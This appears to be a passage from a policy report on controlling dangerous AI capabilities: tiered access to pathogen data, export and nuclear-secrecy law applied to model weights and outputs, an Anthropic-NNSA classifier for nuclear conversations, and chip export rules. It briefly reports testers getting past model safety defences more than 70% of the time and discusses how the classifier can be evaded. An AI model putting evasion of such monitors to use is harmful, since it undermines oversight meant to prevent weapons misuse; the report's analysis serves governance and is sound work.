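| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Pre-screening | As above, plus facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

The BDL scale is unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name. A project can use BDL-4 data without involving a level-4 laboratory, or any laboratory.

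As drafted, the framework's restricted tiers cover only viruses. Data on anthrax bacteria or protein toxins would fall into BDL-0, although both have a long history as weapons. The framework focuses on pandemics, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, but this focus leaves part of the biological domain uncovered.

The evidence from filtering applies more to the lower tiers of the scale than to the higher ones. Filtering removed sequences or structures from the training data of ESM3, Evo 2 and the ESM-2 models, and such data mostly belongs in BDL-1, where the rules would be lightest. The highest tiers are based on the view that functional data matters most, because the workings of cells and bodies are too complicated to infer from a genome. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as an assumption that still needs testing, and they admit that several models already use sequences alone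 to predict how well viruses will grow.

Some of the safeguards also need more work. A watermark is a hidden identifier in the data that would let officials trace a leak, but it is hard to preserve when the data is edited. Decoys are false records, such as a protein that could never fold, which alert the operator when someone opens them. They must not end up in legitimate research. BDL-3 calls for confidential computing, in which special hardware hides the data even from the system's administrators. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hiding the data throughout a research project may be impossible.

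### A request to train on restricted data

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would have to work in a trusted research environment, a secure system where they run code on sensitive data without taking the data away. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already work this way with patient records.

Suppose a university group wants to predict which mutations would let a respiratory virus escape current vaccines, so that manufacturers can update them in time. Some of the data it needs is in BDL-3.

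The group and its university sign an agreement that limits them to a project in the public interest and forbids malicious or unduly dangerous work. Each member must log in with at least two proofs of identity and may have to take a course in biosecurity. Reviewers then consider the project, with help from software that scores its risk. The group can't train the model on this data unless the reviewers approve the project first.

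Once the group has approval, the operator gives it access only to the variables it needs. Where possible, these are summaries computed from the sequences instead of the sequences themselves. The group sends in its code, which runs on isolated machines with no incoming internet connection, and the operator decides which software packages it may install. Some existing environments also publish a log of every job. If the group trains a model, the operator has to prevent anyone from extracting its training data.

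Before any result leaves the secure environment, a reviewer checks it for private information and biological danger. Overall statistics can usually leave, but dangerous sequences, workable laboratory protocols and advice on improving a pathogen stay inside. The weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data also stay inside, since a copy would give an outsider much of what the model learned from that data. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention safety tests before a model leaves and conditions on its later use, which presumably apply to models trained on less hazardous data.

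The output check would be the hardest part in this case, because the manufacturer needs a list of mutations that defeat current vaccines, and an attacker would want the same list. A sensible reviewer might give the manufacturer the list but keep it out of the published paper, but the proposal doesn't specify who should decide such cases. The rule on weights also makes the research harder to verify, because other groups could check the model only by applying to use the same environment.

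Existing secure data environments have handled many analyses of health records but have not hosted large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such runs to need special computing clusters or help from the biggest cloud companies. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* suggests using American national laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, which already combine powerful computers with secure data systems and biological laboratories.

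### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to set rules for assigning newly produced data to tiers. The rules would specify which virus families, traits under study and quantities of data put a data set in each tier, and the board would revise them regularly.

The lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself, or delegate them to some of its members. A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body, much as people can appeal decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency.

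The deadline and the appeal respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of biomedical research. Its committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how many days the deadline should allow, although this would matter more than most of the framework to a laboratory waiting to start an experiment.

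They also consider existing rules on dangerous research too vague, because scientists must judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own tiers cover data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. They acknowledge that the Board would have to turn these descriptions into objective rules. Until it did, two committees could easily put the same data set in different tiers.

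The proposal calls for a statute because the rules would bind companies as well as universities with public grants. American biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that take NIH money, which leaves much private research under voluntary commitments. If Congress is slow, the NIH would begin with the researchers it funds under the proposal, as it did for the safety of genetic engineering in the 1970s.

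Others want managed access mainly to make biological data more useful. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) worries that American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems and proposes a managed framework to address this. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, likewise aims to train AI on huge scientific data sets. Making data more useful can be compatible with securing it, as Bloomfield and colleagues also argue, since a well-run secure platform could give approved researchers cleaner data than they have now. But a government that builds such a platform mainly to speed up research may be reluctant to deny people access.

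### Managed access to finished tools

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The framework deals mainly with who may use a biological model once it exists. They developed it from case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. It is guidance for developers and funders and has no legal force.

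One proposal is to base checks on the form of access as much as on the tool. A user who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Access through an application programming interface (API) would need lighter checks, because the user sends queries to the developer's server without ever holding the model's weights, and the developer can watch for suspicious requests.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
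|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

For a level-2 tool, the developer might check an email address and an institutional affiliation. Level 3 adds a video call or an identity document and some sign that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would look at grant documents or call a colleague who knows the project. Carter and Butchello borrow these checks from companies that sell synthetic DNA, which screen orders for dangerous sequences even more strictly. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions and disadvantage researchers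 in poorer countries, so they want flexible criteria and a human making the decision.

Training data connects the two frameworks. Carter and Butchello raise a tool's risk level if its makers trained or tested it on new experimental data. Their example of a level-4 tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new measurements of what different variants do. A model trained on the most restricted BDL data would probably also be level 4. If its weights could not leave the trusted research environment, outsiders could use it only through an API, under rules like NTI's.

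On its own, the NTI framework relies on developers to judge their own tools honestly and to want to do the extra work. They have shown little sign of this so far. The survey that Chan and colleagues cite found no relation between how open a tool was and how much it could help someone do harm.

### Public data and models that generalise

The BDL rules would cover only newly created data, and nobody can withdraw what is already online. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is in the public domain. The proposal would therefore do little to stop people from building models with existing sequences.

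Data controls could have more effect on later models, if functional data turns out to be as important as their proponents believe. Much of that data does not exist yet. As new experiments came under the rules each year, the public collection would become a smaller share of what a strong model needs. The benefit depends on acting before laboratories publish the best data sets and on data remaining expensive to produce. Chan and colleagues describe laboratories that design proteins, build and test them automatically, and feed the results back into the model. As that process becomes cheaper, developers will depend less on other people's data.

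A model might also learn the dangerous skill from permitted data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt whether exclusion would limit models much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The 2026 protein experiments are evidence against this objection but don't refute it. The models needed examples from a virus family to perform well on that family, but the filtered models still improved somewhat on viruses as their size increased. The largest had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the 98 billion of the biggest ESM3. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the framework if models could generalise well enough from sequences or other limited types of data.

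### Countries that do not join

Researchers can move data across borders in seconds, and a country with looser rules could attract the work and the people doing it. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. They expect countries to agree because none gains from spreading such capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for shared rules. However, that precedent concerns sharing data, which is a different task from getting rivals to withhold it.

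An American rule alone could still help against small groups that depend on published data. Most of the data in the higher tiers comes from the United States, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with Pannu and the law professor Doni Bloomfield. The rule would not stop a state with its own laboratories. *The time window before biological AI spreads* also warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could do if its makers trained it on secret or state-controlled data.

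International health policy also favours openness. The World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics. The lower tiers could probably be compatible with that position, because some sharing already comes with conditions. GISAID, a widely used database of influenza genomes, has users register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Applying BDL-3 rules to foreign scientists would be much harder, especially if they had supplied the samples.

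### Would it have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, tests the BDL proposal against the dates of the early response to COVID-19. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, and before the WHO declared a pandemic in March, laboratories around the world were studying the virus's structure and how it attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates.

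Under the framework, the genome would have been in at least BDL-1, so users would have needed some form of managed access, though this might have caused little delay. The bigger problem is the functional work, such as measuring how mutations affect the virus's ability to bind to human cells or escape antibodies, much of which the blog post puts in BDL-3 or even BDL-4. Limiting the controls to new data would not have helped, because all the data on this virus was new.

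Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the objection and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could make such exceptions. The blog post replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how large the outbreak would become. A panel, which might not yet have met, would have had to judge an unfamiliar virus on little evidence while vaccine designers waited for the data.

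The objection is a good one, but it applies to an exemption that needs approval before it begins. A government could make the exemption automatic, for example when health authorities report human infections with a previously unknown virus, and let a panel restore the restrictions later. Researchers who already had clearance could also keep working without a new application. However, restoring the restrictions would not recall anything already published. If the outbreak died out after a few hundred cases, functional data on a virus to which almost nobody had immunity would stay online.

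## Controlling nuclear, classified and export-controlled information

Limiting access to biological data would mostly require new law, but the United States already has laws protecting nuclear weapons information, military secrets and arms designs, some of which carry long prison sentences. These laws were written with documents and people in mind, so it is often unclear whether they apply to training a model, to the resulting weights, or only to the model's answers.

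| Body of law | Training | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Only if the training data is already Restricted Data | Possibly, if people can extract weapons information from them | Probably, if they contain weapons information |
| Ordinary classification | Yes, if the training data is classified | Almost certainly, if the model learned from classified data | Yes, if they reveal classified information |
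| Arms-export rules | Only if foreign nationals or foreign sites have access to controlled data | Unsettled | Probably, but the responsible agencies have not said so |

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act controls Restricted Data, which is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes two unique features of this category. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. It also does not have to belong to the government, so a private person can create it.

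The Act forbids private individuals to communicate Restricted Data to unauthorised people, but not to generate it. Quist notes, however, that someone without a clearance might not even be allowed to keep what they had created. A company therefore seems to break no rule by training a model on published physics, even if the resulting model can explain how a weapon works. The legal risk begins when other people get access to the model. The Act directly affects training only if the training data is already restricted, because nobody may give such data to engineers who lack clearance.

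A criminal conviction requires that the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that the data would be used that way. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for intent and ten years for reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, point out that the Attorney General can also seek an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act. This may be the more useful power for AI, since it could stop a release before it happened. They add that officials could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

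In practice, the government has usually achieved its aims by asking. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies at its request. In the 1960s four companies stopped research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to. The centrifuge case is the closer precedent for stopping AI development because it halted the research, not just its publication. But the companies had accepted government permits for access to restricted information, and most AI developers have not.

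### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced the design together from information he collected openly. The department sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article revealed "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

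Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction in March, with some misgivings. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. According to Zhang and Henderson, he did not examine the magazine's intentions separately. Once the government had shown that the information could do harm, he appeared to assume that the publisher had reason to believe it could.

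The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while an appeal was pending, a local newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped its case, the court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on the dispute. Quist calls the case the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

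The case is a weak precedent because it produced only a temporary order from one trial judge, which became pointless as soon as someone else published. It also did not involve a new discovery, because the government had already generated and classified the information in Morland's article, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy. Officials have classified private inventions without going to court, most clearly in 2001, when the Secretary of Energy restricted information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Former and current officials told Secrecy News of at least two earlier instances.

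### Could weights be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open-weight model might be "born secret". If the public can retrieve nuclear weapons information from it, the weights, or perhaps only the part that holds the information, might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. If a developer keeps the weights closed and can stop the model from revealing the information, only the outputs might be Restricted Data. They draw this distinction because a developer can filter a closed model's answers but has very little control over what an open one reveals.

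This is a sensible account of the risk but an awkward reading of the Act, which defines Restricted Data by its content. A bomb design is still Restricted Data when it is locked in a safe, and the same would apply to weapons information behind a model's filter. If open weights contain weapons information, an identical copy on a company's own servers must contain it too, although publishing the weights communicates the information to everyone. If content determines what counts as Restricted Data, closed developers would also have a problem, because their engineers might be holding it without clearance.

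The distinction also depends on how well the filters work. Zhang and Henderson themselves call safeguards added after training fairly porous. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* cites research in which professional testers got past safety defences more than 70% of the time. If a filter fails that often, it is hard to argue that it prevents the model from communicating the information it contains.

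It can also be hard to decide whether a model contains a secret. The model might have memorised a design, or it might know enough physics to work one out when asked. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work. It did not classify his knowledge of physics, which is the closer comparison for a model that can only derive a design. Zhang and Henderson want the government to settle how the Act applies to AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

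Under Department of Energy rules from 1998, the government can treat privately generated information as Restricted Data only after the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decides so in writing. A developer would therefore probably hear from the department before being prosecuted. Neither official appears to have announced such a decision about an AI model.

The rule on intent could discourage developers from disclosing risks. In October 2024 Anthropic warned that models were getting substantially closer to posing real risks in cyber operations and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that such warnings could help prove that a developer had reason to expect harm. A company that never tested its model would not produce this evidence.

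The government would have its strongest case for an injunction if open weights reliably gave users a workable weapon design, and a court might well block their release. An injunction would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights, just as it achieved little after the *Madison Press Connection* printed its letter.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Act as a precedent for going further and classifying AI research itself. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, which would face a constitutional challenge as a prior restraint (a government order that blocks speech before publication). Some historical evidence suggests that withholding research can work. In 1940 American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and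 never obtained enough of it. But nuclear fission was then a new field with few researchers, whereas AI's basic methods are already public.

### Classified information and need to know

Most other national security information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it meets the conditions in an executive order. If a privately developed model identifies a weakness in a military radar from public sources, the output is not automatically classified. A developer can still break the rules by training on classified files without permission.

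Access to classified information requires both a security clearance and a need to know. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied the need-to-know rule strictly, giving workers only the information their jobs required. Quist records that this restriction significantly delayed the project at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge.

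The need-to-know rule is hard to apply to a model trained on secrets. When a model only reads a classified file to answer a question, its weights stay the same, and the surrounding software can check whether the user is allowed to see that file. Training on the file changes the weights, and the model may memorise parts of it. Fortune (2026) warns that the right prompts could then draw out confidential material. An analyst cleared to study one country's missiles might receive an answer based on an informant's report about another country, with no sign of where it came from. Deleting the original file would not remove what the model had learned.

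Agencies could train a separate copy of the model for each group of secrets, but they would lose much of the benefit of combining information. They could also leave the most sensitive files out of training and let the model look them up for users with permission. Either way, they would have to guard the weights as carefully as the most secret data used in training.

### The Pentagon's training plans

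In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data (summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Companies would bring a copy of a model to an accredited data centre and train it there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials planned to test the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

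MIT Technology Review considered this the first known sign that makers of large language models might train on classified data. Earlier contracts covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data. But an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes language models as already being fine-tuned inside isolated classified networks. Both accounts could be true if agencies were adapting models themselves before they considered letting the leading companies do it.

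Owning the data doesn't settle who controls the trained weights. The contracts would need to stop a company from copying the weights to its commercial servers, because the copy would contain some of the secrets. They would also need to stop it from using the trained model's answers to improve its public products, a form of distillation it might want to try even if it left the weights behind.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Several of its provisions would make it easier to train models on classified data, though it doesn't expressly mention such training. Agencies may customise commercial models, or develop their own when security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Officials had 90 days to plan how to give agencies enough computing power,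 including high-security AI facilities, and 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models, accessible from several separate secure networks.

The exchanges create the most obvious conflict with the need-to-know principle. An agency that shares a model trained on its secrets may also share the secrets. The memorandum called for a classified annex, a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a set of basic security practices, any of which might address the problem. The deadlines passed in early September and early October 2026, and there appears to be no public record of whether officials met them.

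So far, the public evidence concerns the use of AI on classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May to deploy their models on these networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists eight. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, which had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By September, officials had moved about 90% of the military's classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Vincent also describes models tuned for government users on GenAI.mil, but that platform is unclassified. By early December, neither the Pentagon nor the companies appeared to have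 announced the start of training on classified data.

### Technical data and the export rules

American export rules cover information as well as goods. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data needed to design, produce or operate military items. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under either set of rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign national in the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export".

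Deemed exports matter during development because AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals. If an engineer from another country asks an internal model a technical question and gets controlled information, the company may have broken the law before releasing anything. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. An AI laboratory's plan would include logging employees' conversations with internal models, screening staff, restricting access and auditing regularly.

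The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the Just Security article, tested whether public models could produce information that ITAR probably controls. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items the rules cover. It asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced such information in at least one category.

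The tests show that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The institute did not measure how often the models produced controlled information, and nobody built the items to check whether the answers were correct. A plausible but wrong design for a missile part could look like controlled data to an expert but be of little use to a foreign engineer. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people misuse the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

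The institute argues that existing law already treats such an answer as an export when it goes to a foreign user. The definitions depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a program wrote it. The user receives the information, so the exporter must be someone else, most plausibly the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil liability under these rules doesn't require fault, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

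A developer could reply that it did not choose to send anything. The EAR define an exporter as someone with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item, and a company doesn't know in advance what a model will answer. The developer could also point out that the rules exclude published information, which makes up much of a model's training data. The institute responds that the developer controls access and safeguards, and that a model can combine published facts into something nobody has published. It also argues that a private answer to one user does not count as publication.

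The institute is persuasive about what counts as controlled information but less persuasive about who exports it. Lawyers wrote the rules for people who knew what they were sending. When the article appeared, neither department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export rules in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. That order applied to the models as a whole and did not settle the status of individual answers.

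Even a developer that wanted to comply would find it difficult. An expert can take hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the answer also depends on who receives it. A company might need no licence to send the information to a Canadian in Canada, need one to share it with a South African in the United States, and be barred from sending it to a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about their nationality and location. Blocking every topic on the control lists would stop models from helping with large parts of aerospace, computing and advanced manufacturing, and users could turn to Chinese models instead. The institute therefore wants stricter requirements for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest.

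### Checking for secrets a developer may not see

A developer can read the export control lists but not the nuclear secrets that it must keep its model from revealing. To find out whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to prompt it and judge the answer, but only people with clearance know which answers are correct. If an answer is correct, the tester may have created Restricted Data. The same difficulty affects training data, because leaked documents remain classified after they appear online, and a developer that copies much of the web may collect some without recognising them.

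The government has dealt with a similar problem before. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice to anyone working on ways to separate isotopes, the different forms of an element. Uranium is enriched by separating its isotopes. Anyone who demonstrated a separation process had to notify the commission, which would tell them how to classify and report it. The public could know which kind of work required a report without learning any secrets.

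A modern version could require AI developers to contact the Department of Energy when a model reached a published score on harmless physics and engineering tests. Experts with security clearances would then examine the model. Zhang and Henderson want a similar system, with clear thresholds and a formal process, because private conversations with officials may suit a few large companies but not the smaller developers that come after them. For open-weight models, the examination would be of little use unless it took place before release, preferably on versions saved during training.

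### The nuclear classifier

As a partial solution, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, built a classifier that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that separate weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. To test the classifier without exposing users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier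 had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve the classifier.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its labels were correct 96.2% of the time, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could plausibly flag none in a sample that small. In real use, most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so a false-alarm rate of even 1% could produce more false alarms than real detections.

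After Anthropic began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, although a second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but real attackers would probably try harder to disguise their questions.

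Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and lead author of *Mind the Gap*, has dismissed as security theatre Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon. The AI Now Institute summarises her objection this way: a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. The objection has some force, since a model can't repeat a classified measurement it has never seen. But Morland and Phillips worked without classified documents, and the government still considered what they produced dangerous. A model that reasons well about published physics might produce similar material.

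The classifier does not control training, and it protects only models that run on a developer's own servers. The NNSA's list of warning signs might be more useful for preventing unauthorised development if developers also used it to screen training data. They could then remove suspicious documents before training, without having to know which ones contained real secrets.

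## Controlling access to computing power

People with access to a chip cannot copy it as they could a document or data set. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks, so the companies that make, house and rent out chips have several chances to refuse a developer before the model is trained. Controls on chips are much less effective after training. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few.

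American law on access to chips is mostly export law, which covers foreign buyers and users and rarely affects an American company training a model in the United States.

### From chip maker to customer

According to Barnett, a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

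American rules give chip factories a reason to refuse some orders, because a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the chip's designer or its parent company is in certain countries. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad.

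Control weakens after the first sale. A distributor may sell to a server maker, which supplies a data centre, which leases machines to a cloud company, which sells computing time through a reseller. Each company knows its own customer but may not know the final user.

| Link | What it can refuse | What it can observe | What it must tell the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or factory | An order | Number of chips and the first buyer | Details of restricted exports, when it applies for a licence |
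| Distributor or server maker | A resale | The next buyer and the delivery address | The same, plus reports on some sales in higher-risk countries |
| Data-centre operator | Space, power or a connection | Chips installed, electricity and network traffic | Nothing routine about its clusters |
| Cloud provider or reseller | An account or a large job | Account details, payment, chips and hours | Nothing routine about its customers |
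| Customer | Not applicable | The purpose, the data and the finished model | Nothing routine |

The 2023 executive order had required companies to report very large computing clusters, but that duty ended with the order.

### The policy statement of May 2025

The rule that comes closest to addressing unauthorised development appears in the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, issued on 13 May 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The statement explains when supplying chips for AI training may require a licence.

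The statement concerns training AI models for companies or other organisations headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A supplier may need a licence if it knows that the model is for a user or purpose connected with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This applies to anyone who exports chips to a foreign cloud provider that will train the model for such an organisation, and to anyone who transfers chips already abroad, or changes their use, for the same purpose. It also applies to Americans who provide any support, contract work or employment that may assist the training, even if they never handle a chip.

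The statement therefore calls for a licence only if the supplier knows both whom the training is for and how the model will be used. A supplier who knows that a Chinese retailer will train a shopping assistant does not need a licence under this statement, although other rules may still require one.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and suppliers may not "self-blind" by avoiding questions. Suppose a cloud company in another country orders 200 chips and mentions that its client is a Chinese institute that analyses satellite images for military intelligence. The seller needs a licence, or should at least stop and ask BIS. If the same institute rents computing power through a new company with a bland name and a plausible business plan, the seller may find nothing suspicious, so the knowledge test works best against careless buyers and sellers.

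BIS published guidance on warning signs at the same time. It told chip sellers to look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the server and cooling.

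Companies that supply goods without a required licence risk civil or criminal penalties. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can also restrict foreign companies' access to American goods by putting them on its Entity List, even if they have broken no rule.

The statement leaves out many activities in the sensitive domains. A separate section of the export regulations covers ordinary military uses. The description also would not fit a criminal group training a model for cyber attacks or an American laboratory working on a dangerous biological model in the United States.

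The statement gives BIS's reading of existing rules and is not itself a regulation. Still, Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the guidance put exporters on notice, which makes it harder for them to deny knowledge later. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement* (2025), an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists it as adopted, and BIS does not appear to have withdrawn it by early December 2026. The November 2026 rule added a new section to the same part of the regulations without a clear explanation of how that section relates to the statement, but most likely both apply.

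### The chip rules in 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip policy in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, provided the recipient screens remote users. In May, BIS confirmed in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that its licence rules apply to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

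Renting computing power remained the large gap in export controls. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley alert. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in a third country.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, closes part of that gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The requirement applies whatever the computing power is used for, except commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops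 use, and officials no longer have to show that anyone knew about a weapons programme.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, as would a smaller number of any faster chip.

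Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together, and that the rule also applies when a data centre later changes its customers. Operators that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters don't need this licence if the recipient belongs to an American company and they file reports.

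The November rule still regulates the movement of chips, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that the bill does not say which chips, countries or uses BIS should restrict, so its effect would depend on later regulations. A companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote in late July, and Congress does not appear to have passed either bill since. A brief from the research institute IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

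Congress may act on chips sooner through its annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export bills to the defence bill. For at least 18 months, one would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require ways to check whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination.

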